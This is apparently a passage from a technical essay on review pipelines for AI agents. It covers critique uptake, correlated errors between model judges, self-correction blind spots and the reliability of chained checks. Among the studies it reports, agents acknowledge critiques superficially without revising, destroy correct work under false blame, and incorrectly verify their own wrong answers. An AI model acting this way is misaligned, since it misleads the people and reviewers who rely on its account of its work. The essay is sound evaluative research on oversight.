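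The higher uptake also applied to false alarms. As the fourth row shows, agents in open discussion changed correct answers after 29% of them, compared with 8% in the pipeline. Open discussion therefore raised both *r* and *d* in the formula. It still did better overall because these problems were hard enough to leave many wrong answers to fix.

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to improve the pipeline:

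| Version of the pipeline | Final accuracy | Useful critiques after which the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2% | 33.6% |
| Doer must acknowledge each critique | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| Critique placed directly in the doer's working context | 86.3% | 22.7% |
| More rounds of internal revision | 86.3% | not reported |

Forcing the doer to acknowledge critiques made matters worse. The doer could satisfy this instruction by writing that it had considered the objection and then submit the same answer. Yang and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with superficial compliance, although they did not examine its cause. A doer's written reply is therefore poor evidence that it has acted on a critique, and comparing the drafts from before and after the critique is a better test.

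Putting the critique directly into the doer's context gave better results than forced acknowledgment, but the reason is unclear. Accuracy was about one point higher than in the original pipeline, yet uptake, which Yang and colleagues measured as the share of useful critiques that changed the answer, fell from 33.6% to 22.7%. Higher uptake by that measure therefore cannot explain the improvement.

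The researchers are also cautious about what caused the main result. The pipeline and the open discussion differ in what the agents can see, how they talk and who must approve an answer, and any of these differences could matter. Uptake is high in open discussion partly because its rules let an objection block the submission. The researchers could not tell whether the pipeline's doer failed to take in a critique or took it in but gave more weight to its own reasoning.

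A smaller replication used Gemma 3 27B for the agents on 835 problems. The dedicated reviewer was again more precise (0.881 against 0.722), and uptake was again far lower (9.2% against 74.2%), but this time the pipeline with the dedicated reviewer had the higher final accuracy. Across the two models, neither precision nor uptake predicted which design would solve more problems.

### Changed answers that are still wrong

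Research on whether review improves a model's answers goes back to 2023, when models usually reviewed their own work. Madaan and colleagues reported gains when a model revised its answers using its own feedback. Huang and colleagues then found that self-review without outside feedback did not improve reasoning and often made it worse. Du and colleagues reported higher accuracy when several agents debated their answers.

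These results came from much older models, and only some hold up on newer ones. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) repeated Du's debate with GPT-4.1 on 100 school-level word problems. Accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, because the model already got 91% right before the debate. Huang's finding did recur when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%.

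The cause of these failures is less certain. Tyen and colleagues attributed them to models' difficulty in detecting mistakes, but Tanveer's self-review rejected 85% of the wrong drafts and still led to few repairs. However, Tyen's models were given the correct location of the mistake, which a rejection alone does not provide, and Tanveer did not measure how often the critiques identified the actual mistake.

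*Detection Without Correction* is best known for finding that 53 to 94% of revisions were wrong. That range covers 14 combinations of model, test and method (debate or self-correction), using five models from GPT-4.1 down to a Llama model with one billion parameters. Nilayam and colleagues counted a "detection" whenever an agent's answer differed from the one it had received, for any reason, including random variation. Tanveer's summary of this work describes the figure more narrowly, as the share of revisions that fail after a reviewer flags an error.

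By that measure, 74% of the answers that Tanveer's doer changed after self-review ended up wrong, as did 50% of those it changed after review by gpt-oss-20b. Yet the reviews by gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy by 12 points. Changing one wrong answer to another uses tokens but doesn't affect accuracy. Accuracy rises only if the doer repairs more answers than it damages, and the share of changed answers that are wrong doesn't show whether it did, because that share counts failed repairs together with damaged answers.

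One of Nilayam and colleagues' own results contradicts their prediction that adding agents or rounds cannot improve expected accuracy as long as most changed answers are wrong. When GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% even though 84% of the changed answers were wrong. The researchers suspect that much of this gain came from majority voting among the three agents, which is plausible, but voting is part of what extra agents provide.

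The paper also states that fewer than 2% of changes affected answers that had been correct. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in accuracy on the science questions, where GPT-4.1 changed about 22% of its answers and a third of the new answers were correct. If nearly all the answers it changed had been wrong, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points instead of falling by 2. Unreadable answers could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The paper is good evidence that many revisions fail, but weaker evidence of how often they replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

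### Correct work under a false accusation

An agent that accepts a mistaken criticism can do more damage on live systems than on a mathematics problem, where a wrong answer is easy to replace. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* with 365 tasks in which an agent's work was correct but a later message blamed the agent for a fault.

In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch. The certificate is correctly installed, the project's history records its approval, and no replacement exists. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged these facts but still removed the certificate setting, which cut off encrypted access to the site. Three other models kept it and asked the certificate provider to check.

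The tasks are designed to give an agent good evidence for its work but no way to confirm it, because the decisive facts are in a system it cannot reach. The sensible response is to leave the work alone and ask for more information. A program measures damage by replaying events that depend on the work, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, and counting how many fail.

Fourteen models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, damaged correct work in between 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. Stronger models more often cited evidence supporting their work but damaged it anyway. Claude Opus 5 caused damage in 19.7% of its runs, and more than half of these (11.5% of all its runs) followed this pattern.

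These percentages don't estimate *d* for ordinary review, because the accusations came from colleagues, managers or the project's own files, and many were written to apply pressure. But a doer also receives a watcher's critique as an instruction to fix something, and the critique may carry similar authority. A builder can't count on the reluctance to change answers that protected the correct ones in Tanveer's experiment.

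Mao and colleagues also tested some remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, which together damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs across four agent programs. The rate fell to 13.2% with a written rule that the agent must present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. It fell to 11.9% with a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time, and to 10.8% with a version of the gate that switched on only when the agent seemed to be giving in without good reason.

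All the accusations in this benchmark are false, so an agent that ignored every complaint would get a perfect score. Mao and colleagues did not test whether their remedies also stop agents from fixing real faults. The comparison of the pipeline with open discussion showed that a system that resists false alarms can also ignore useful critiques. A rule that asks for evidence might help agents tell the two apart, if the watcher can supply it.

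### Would the tokens do more good in a single agent?

A pipeline that beats its own unreviewed drafts may still be a poor use of tokens. The two-model version of Tanveer's pipeline used 5.3 times as many tokens as the drafts alone. With about the same number of tokens, the doer could have attempted each problem five times and given its most common answer. Tanveer did not test this, so his 12-point gain shows that review helped, but not that it was the best use of the tokens.

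*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six published multi-agent designs. All seven used GPT-4.1, with the same tools and scoring, on 3,302 tasks in mathematics, reading, coding and other areas. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Design | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 |
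| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 |

Only EvoAgent, which generates and refines the instructions for its agents, beat the single agent overall. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and was slightly less accurate.

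Fu and colleagues examined ChatEval's answers to 371 school-level word problems from one run. Between the first agent's answer and the final output, 36 answers went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, so keeping the first answer every time would have produced 30 more correct results. At least one answer was still correct at the end of the discussion but missing from the final output, so the agents' arguments were not the only cause of the lost answers.

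Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. ChatEval scored 85% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 63% for the single agent, but 4% on AIME problems, compared with 49%. LLM-Debate gained almost 10 points on one of the two coding tests. Results also depended on the model. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web research and reading files, Jarvis with GPT-4.1 beat the single agent by 9 points and used fewer tokens. With Qwen3-32B, all six multi-agent designs did worse than the single agent on the same questions. Each GAIA result comes from a single run.

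These are general multi-agent designs, and most have no watcher that accepts or rejects a draft. Fu and colleagues rebuilt them in a common framework that may not suit each one equally well. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, and newer models may coordinate better. The designs didn't have equal budgets either. Each agent call had the same step limit, but a design could make as many calls as its structure required. CAMEL and Jarvis might have scored higher with the single agent's 23,700 tokens, and the single agent might have matched EvoAgent with 30,000.

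Yang and colleagues' experiment used a stronger baseline, because its single agent could also retry after the evaluator rejected an answer. On the two easiest of the ten difficulty levels, adding other agents raised final accuracy by at most about 2 points. On levels 6 to 9, the dedicated reviewer added about 10 to 16 points and open discussion added about 14 to 20. The formula predicts smaller gains on easier levels, because a doer that gets nearly everything right leaves few errors to fix.

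The single agent still solved problems at the lowest cost, and open discussion at the highest. Yang and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of submissions but not the same number of tokens, so some of the gain on hard problems may come from the extra computation rather than the criticism. To separate the two, a researcher would have to give the single agent the reviewer's tokens for longer reasoning or more drafts, and neither Yang's group nor Fu's did so.

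## What do watchers miss, and why?

If the watcher accepts a wrong draft, the draft stays wrong, however good the doer is at revising. Watchers accept wrong drafts for five main reasons. The watcher may make the same mistake as the doer, adopt the doer's reasoning, lack the evidence or requirements it needs, check only the form of the work, or be too weak for the task. These causes need different remedies. For example, a fresh session removes the doer's reasoning from the watcher's context, but it won't correct an error that both agents learned in training.

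### When two models make the same mistake

A watcher that solves the problem itself will still accept a wrong answer if it arrives at the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

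Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and architectures. Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

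These percentages cover only the questions both models get wrong, so they are not false-accept rates. Suppose a doer gets 20 questions wrong, and a watcher that answers the questions itself gets 10 of those 20 wrong too. If they give the same wrong answer to 6 of those 10, or 60%, the watcher accepts 6 of the doer's errors and catches 14. A better watcher might get only 5 of the 20 wrong and match the doer's answer on 4 of them, or 80%, which means it catches 16 errors even though its own mistakes are more like the doer's.

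Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Some judges overrated models from their own company by an especially large margin. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models favour their own texts when rating them. But the judge in this test didn't rate any text, so shared mistakes alone can produce what looks like favouritism.

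The pattern persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. The judges were right 91 to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8%, two independent judges would both be wrong on about 0.6% of the pairs, and 7.7 times that is roughly 5%. When one judge was wrong, a given second judge would then make the same error more than half the time.

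Choosing a judge from another company may or may not help. In Hossain and colleagues' data, errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The lowest correlation in Hossain and colleagues' study, 0.07, was between frontier models and small open models, but the small models were wrong on about a third of the pairs.

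*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives an example of a shared blind spot. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction where the reference label indicated none.

Some of these shared errors may come from wrong labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so their "errors" coincide. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised scoring models and general language models differed from human raters in the same places, and lists disagreement among the raters as one possible cause. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels for their small open judges, and the correlation hardly changed. However, a few wrong labels would matter much more for judges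 that are wrong only 8% of the time.

### When the watcher inherits the doer's reasoning

A model may recognise a mistake in someone else's text but overlook the same mistake in its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the model corrected a user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply began with that claim, it ended the reply without correcting it.

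Tsui's "self-correction blind spot" compares the two situations:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in a user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%.

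This figure is a ratio of two accuracies, measured on errors that Tsui planted, though Han cites it as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest, whoever seemed to have written them. For these models, moving the review to a fresh session would have exposed only a small share of their real errors.

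The 14 models also answer without a long reasoning phase. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Typical training examples for ordinary chat models contain no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while two collections written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

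In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) moved a wrong claim from an agent's own thoughts into a user message, a tool result or a memory block, without changing a character of the claim. They tested 12 combinations of model and task on 30 problems each. In ten of the 12 combinations, at least one of the new positions significantly increased how often the agent explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The final answers did not become more accurate, because the agents had often silently worked out the right answer anyway. Part of the effect came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, which shows the agent where to look and is a hint that a real watcher doesn't get.

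When 2026 models review their own work, they find errors but introduce new ones. In *SIRIS* (2026), models decided whether a recommendation was still valid when the simulation behind it contained errors, and then reviewed their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 decisions and made 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, a net gain of only two correct decisions.

A watcher with a separate context receives the draft as outside material, which should avoid the problem Tsui describes. It can still adopt an earlier agent's conclusion if the pipeline includes that conclusion in its input. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later agents could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. The pilot was small and is reported in a preprint without peer review, and Song does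 not rely on its conclusions.

### Missing evidence, shallow checks and weak watchers

Without the filings, the reviewers in Singh and Pawar's experiment could not tell that a plausible cost was wrong. Missing evidence can also cause false alarms. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that a reviewer read only a paper's abstract and then claimed that the paper undermined the novelty of a proposed idea. The claim was false, but the agent refining the idea accepted it without checking.

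A watcher may also have the evidence but check the wrong property. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines incomplete verification as establishing that "it runs" rather than "it works as requested". In the checkout example, a watcher that empties the basket and sees no crash has established only that the checkout runs, and it does not catch the missing delivery charge. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that worked in a fixed sequence. The later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

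In Tanveer's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was too weak to be a useful reviewer. A watcher can also become too weak when the doer improves. Han cites evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. Similarly, Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. Replacing the doer's model is therefore a reason to measure the watcher's recall again, even if the watcher has not changed.

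### Song's four kinds of independence

Song distinguishes four ways in which a reviewer can be independent of the model that produced the work:

- Context: the reviewer does not see the conversation that produced the draft.
- Time: the reviewer works in a single pass and has no memory of earlier reviews.
- Structure: the reviewer is not subordinate to the doer, which might make it defer.
- Model: the reviewer is a different model, usually from another developer.

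Song's experiment focuses on the last of these. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song compared ten kinds of review in 900 sessions. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by line number, keywords and error type.

| Reviewer | Also saw the original request | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
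|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Same model, new session | No | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same model, original session | Yes | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
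| Same model, new sub-agent | Yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same model, second pass in original session | Yes | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the two preceding columns into one score, which is high only if both are high. Song compared each other kind of review with a review by the same model in a new session. Only the second pass, in which the model reviewed the work again in the same conversation, differed significantly, and it was worse.

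A clean context made little difference. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that a new session was better at finding errors than the original one, but the test behind that claim used only the first of three runs. The new-session reviews had an F1 of 37.2% in that run, then 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two.

A second model made more difference when Song combined two reviews. One review by the same model in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by the same model found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.006, 95% confidence interval 7 to 22 points).

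But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Its single review in this comparison found 64 errors, as many as the two same-model reviews together. On the 29 artifacts for which all the calls succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.184). The experiment therefore supports adding a strong outside reviewer, but does not show that mixing models is better than using the strong reviewer twice.

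Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, which is the number of errors that both reviews found divided by the number that at least one of them found.

| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same model, two new sessions | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4, two sessions | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sessions | 55.1% |
| Same model, new session and original session | 59.9% |
| Same model in a new session, and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
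| Same model in a new session, and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

Overlap fell when the model changed but not when the session changed. Some of the decrease may come from differences in how many errors each reviewer found, because a reviewer that finds few errors cannot overlap fully with one that finds many. The different models' misses were still correlated. If they had been independent, the pair that found 85 errors would have found about 96.

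### How far to trust the experiment

Song audited the session records before the analysis and excluded some. In one run of reviews in the original session, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they might not have been genuine model output. Excluding this run raised the original session's F1 from 24.5% to 27.1%, which removed most of the new session's apparent advantage. Song also excluded 14 failed calls to outside models, which an earlier scoring had counted as reviews that found nothing. The remaining same-model reviews have no raw output, and Song describes them as unverified.

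The headline comparison also uses a favourable combination of runs. The same model found 56 errors in its first new-session run, 37 in the second and 29 in the third. Depending on which runs are combined, the mixed pair found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and two same-model reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The mixed pair's lowest result is still above the highest for two same-model reviews, but the combinations reuse the same few runs, so they are not independent replications.

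The matching program is another source of doubt. It counts a finding as a match if it cites the right line, even if it describes a different problem. It also compares keywords with an answer key in Korean, although 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were in English. The program may therefore have missed some matches in those reviews and made the outside reviewers look better by comparison. Song did not check the program's matches by hand.

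### Which errors reviewers find

Each artifact contained five planted errors, one of each type. The table gives the share of each type that an average review found. GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models received the original request, but the same-model reviewer did not.

| Type of error | Same model, new session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
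| Internal contradiction | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Failure to handle the context of use | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Missing functionality | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

All four reviewers were better at finding false or contradictory statements than at finding omissions. A reviewer can compare a statement on the page with information it already has or with another passage, but to find an omission it has to identify something that the text does not mention.

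Giving a watcher the original request, which describes what the work needs to contain, evidently does not ensure that it checks the work against those requirements. The three reviewers that saw the request found 14 to 21% of the missing functions, and the one that did not see it found 19%, though the comparison is rough because these are different models. A builder could ask for a separate decision on each requirement, but Song did not test this.

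Results also varied by type of artifact. On code, the same model had an F1 of 40.7% and GPT-5.4 had 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors in code, but a smaller share of its findings matched planted errors. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 42.1% to the same model's 24.5%, and all six outside-model conditions scored higher than all four same-model conditions. The presentation scripts showed no clear pattern. With only ten artifacts of each kind and no significance tests, these results are weak grounds for choosing one model for code and another for prose.

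Across the ten kinds of review, 65 to 79% of the findings matched no planted error. This overstates the number of false comments, because genuine flaws in the original text also counted as unmatched. But some comments were wrong. Song used keywords to attribute 187 of the outside models' 1,995 unmatched findings to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. A watcher whose training data predates a software release could easily make this mistake.

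Filtering findings by severity would still leave many unmatched ones. The outside reviewers labelled 55% of their unmatched findings "major" or "critical", compared with 70% of their matched ones.

These rates come from short, self-contained artifacts. In a change to a large codebase, an error may be visible only in another file, so the rates do not apply directly to everyday code review.

### Verification failures in recorded runs

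Studies of complete agent runs show which failures occur without planted errors. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined runs of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. They used the runs to build MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. The verification group covers stopping too early, missing or incomplete checks, and incorrect checks.

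*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarizes findings that the frameworks failed on 41 to 87% of tasks and that adding a check against the overall goal improved results by 15.6%. Such a check can catch code that runs but doesn't do what the user wanted.

Later studies applied the same labels to newer agents. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which covers more than 1,600 failed runs, found that the most common failures were incorrect verification and ignoring another agent's input. Ignoring input resembles the low uptake in Yang and colleagues' pipeline.

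*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs of investigation agents. The table gives the share of runs with at least one incorrect verification.

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The large gap does not establish that bad checks caused the failures, because an agent that approves its own wrong answer has, almost by definition, verified it incorrectly. More surprisingly, the last column shows that many runs succeeded despite a faulty check. The same work puts incomplete or absent verification at 8.2% of failures and incorrect verification at 9.1%, but it is unclear whether these shares describe its own runs or the original MAST data.

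Not every failure labelled "verification" is a missed error. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) divides these failures more finely, into categories that include making no check, relying on another agent's unchecked confirmation, and finding a problem without acting on it. A better watcher would not help in the last case, because the agent had already found the error.

Automatic labelling adds further uncertainty. Meiklejohn reports that the language-model pipeline for MAST labels reached 94% accuracy against human experts. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) got much poorer results from several open models, with F1 scores from 14 to 38%. Accuracy can be misleading here because most kinds of failure are absent from most runs, so a model that reports no failures can still be right most of the time. Gemma 3 27B, for example, had 69% accuracy but found only about 6% of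 the failures.

MAST also omits many practical problems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub and found that 63% were of types MAST doesn't include. Percentages of MAST failures therefore can't be read as percentages of everything that goes wrong in a live system.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Tsui's 64.5%, Chen and colleagues' results and Song's catch rates all come from tests with planted errors. Planting gives researchers the complete list of errors they need to count what a reviewer missed. But a planted error is added to text that was otherwise consistent, so it may contradict something nearby. When a model makes a mistake itself, it may write the rest of the draft to fit the mistake, leaving no contradiction for a reviewer to notice.

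Han raises the related objection that a verifier can share blind spots with its generator, so these have to be measured on the generator's own errors. Tsui found that many models readily corrected planted errors when these came from a user, but caught at most about a tenth of their own uncorrected errors in the same position. The second set was harder by design, because it contained only errors that the models had already failed to correct.

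Song made a partial check on real mistakes using ReaLMistake, an older dataset of errors in answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. A mixed pair of reviewers found 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two reviews by the model that wrote them (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2), so the advantage seen with planted errors did not reappear. This is weak evidence against Song's main result, because the reviewers dated from early 2024 and judged whole answers instead of locating individual errors. But it is the only part of the study in which models reviewed their own natural mistakes and the answers had independent labels.

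This objection doesn't affect the evidence for shared errors, because Kim and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues counted mistakes that models made on their own. The catch rates depend on planted errors, so they are probably too high for a watcher that shares the doer's model. A team can test its own watcher on past mistakes by its doer that were found through failed tests or user complaints, though this sample leaves out errors that nobody has found yet.

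## How much does each further check add?

If a watcher accepts 30% of wrong drafts, one remedy is to add a second or third watcher. How much they help depends mainly on whether they catch the errors the first one missed.

Suppose a draft has to pass *k* checks in a row and a single rejection removes it. Assume for now that no check ever rejects a correct draft. The correct drafts, a share *p* of the total, then all pass. Each of the others has some chance *m* of passing all *k* checks. The reliability of the work that gets through, meaning the share of it that is correct, is therefore

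reliability = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)·*m*)

### Independent checks

If each check has the same probability α of accepting a wrong draft, regardless of the other checks' results, then *m* = α^*k*. With *p* = 0.5 and α = 0.3, reliability is 76.9% after one check, 91.7% after two and 97.4% after three.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) describes this case using odds, the number of correct drafts divided by the number of wrong ones. Each independent check multiplies the odds by (1 − *f*)/α, its chance of accepting a correct draft divided by its chance of accepting a wrong one. In the earlier example of 100 edits, the odds start at 80 to 20, or 4. The watcher, with *f* = 0.05 and α = 0.3, multiplies them by about 3.2. This raises the odds to about 12.7, which matches the 76 correct and 6 wrong edits in the table. A check that accepts correct and wrong drafts equally often leaves the odds unchanged.

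In Aksu's example, the doer is right 55% of the time, and each check accepts 80% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones. Reliability rises to 83.0% after one check, 95.1% after two and 99.92% after five. However, only about a third of correct drafts pass all five checks, so the doer has to write more drafts. Aksu puts the total at a few dozen model calls, compared with about 1,400 drafts to reach 99.9% by majority vote. The 1,400 figure comes from a cautious bound, and about 950 drafts would be enough, but checking still takes far fewer calls if the independence assumption holds.

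Aksu also proves that checks that all use the same evidence cannot produce a better decision than the best one that evidence allows. A second reader may notice what the first overlooked, but extra readers cannot make up for missing evidence, such as the filings in Singh and Pawar's experiment.

### Correlated checks

A second review of the 20 wrong edits might accept the same 6 as the first (ρ = 1) or, if it is independent, only about 2 of them (ρ = 0). Here ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong draft. By the definition of correlation, the chance that both checks accept a wrong draft is

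*m* = α² + ρ·α·(1 − α)

Han works through an example with *p* = 0.5, α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3. Here *m* is 0.09 + 0.063 = 0.153, so two checks give a reliability of 86.7%, compared with 91.7% if ρ were 0.

For more than two checks, Han gives each wrong draft its own chance of passing a check. A crude mistake might pass 2% of the time and a subtle one 90%. The value of *m* is then the average of this chance raised to the power *k*. Han assumes that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose exact shape follows from α and ρ. Under this assumption, a wrong draft that has already passed *j* checks passes the next one with probability

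(α(1 − ρ) + *j*ρ) / (1 − ρ + *j*ρ)

Multiplying these probabilities for *j* = 0 up to *k* − 1 gives *m*.

| Number of checks | Reliability if independent | Reliability if ρ = 0.3 | Chance that the last check accepts a wrong draft that reaches it (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

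The last column shows a selection effect. The later checks are no worse than the first, but they receive harder errors because the first check removes most of the crude mistakes. The errors it misses are the most likely to get past the next check too.

Each independent check divides the number of surviving errors by 3.3. In Han's example of correlated checks, a similar reduction eventually requires doubling the number of checks. A builder who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining errors 20-fold after five checks and about 3,000-fold after ten.

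In the table, two independent checks (91.7%) do slightly better than three correlated ones (91.3%), so adding one watcher with different weaknesses helps slightly more here than adding two with the same weaknesses as the first.

### The ceiling set by blind spots

In the example above, reliability still approaches 100%, however slowly. It cannot do so if some wrong drafts pass every time. When a share *w* of wrong drafts falls into such a blind spot, *m* never drops below *w*, and reliability never exceeds

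*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)·*w*)

Suppose a doer writes 1,000 drafts, of which 800 are correct, and 20 of the 200 wrong ones pass every check of a given kind. Even if the checks reject the other 180 and keep every correct draft, 800 of the 820 remaining drafts are correct, or 97.6%. More checks of the same kind would not raise that share.

A different kind of check could catch some of the 20 remaining errors. If it caught half of them without rejecting correct work, reliability would rise to 98.8%. Mei and Douglas's vacuity check did something similar with the Fresnel integral.

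### When another check lowers reliability

Real watchers also reject correct drafts. If *c* is the chance that a correct draft passes all *k* checks, the formula becomes

reliability = *p*·*c* / (*p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*m*)

If checks are independent, each further check raises reliability as long as it accepts correct drafts more often than wrong ones, although the pipeline also discards more good work. If checks are correlated, that improvement is no longer guaranteed, because the wrong drafts that passed the earlier checks may be ones that nearly always pass. A further check then helps only if it accepts a larger share of the correct drafts that reach it than of the wrong ones.

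Han illustrates this with a watcher that accepts 67% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones on average. Both rates vary from draft to draft, and half of all drafts start out correct.

| Number of checks | Reliability if independent | Reliability if correlated | Correct drafts that pass every check (correlated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 67% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 75.1% | 46% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% | 18% |
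| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% | 6% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 62.3% | 1% |

The fifth check still helps a little, because it accepts 75.0% of the correct drafts that reach it and 74.2% of the wrong ones. The sixth accepts 76.5% of the correct drafts and 77.7% of the wrong ones, so reliability begins to fall.

This watcher is harsh and rejects a third of all correct drafts, about the same share as Tanveer's self-review did. If it instead had the same 5% chance of rejecting every correct draft, the peak would not come until 31 checks, more than almost any pipeline would run.

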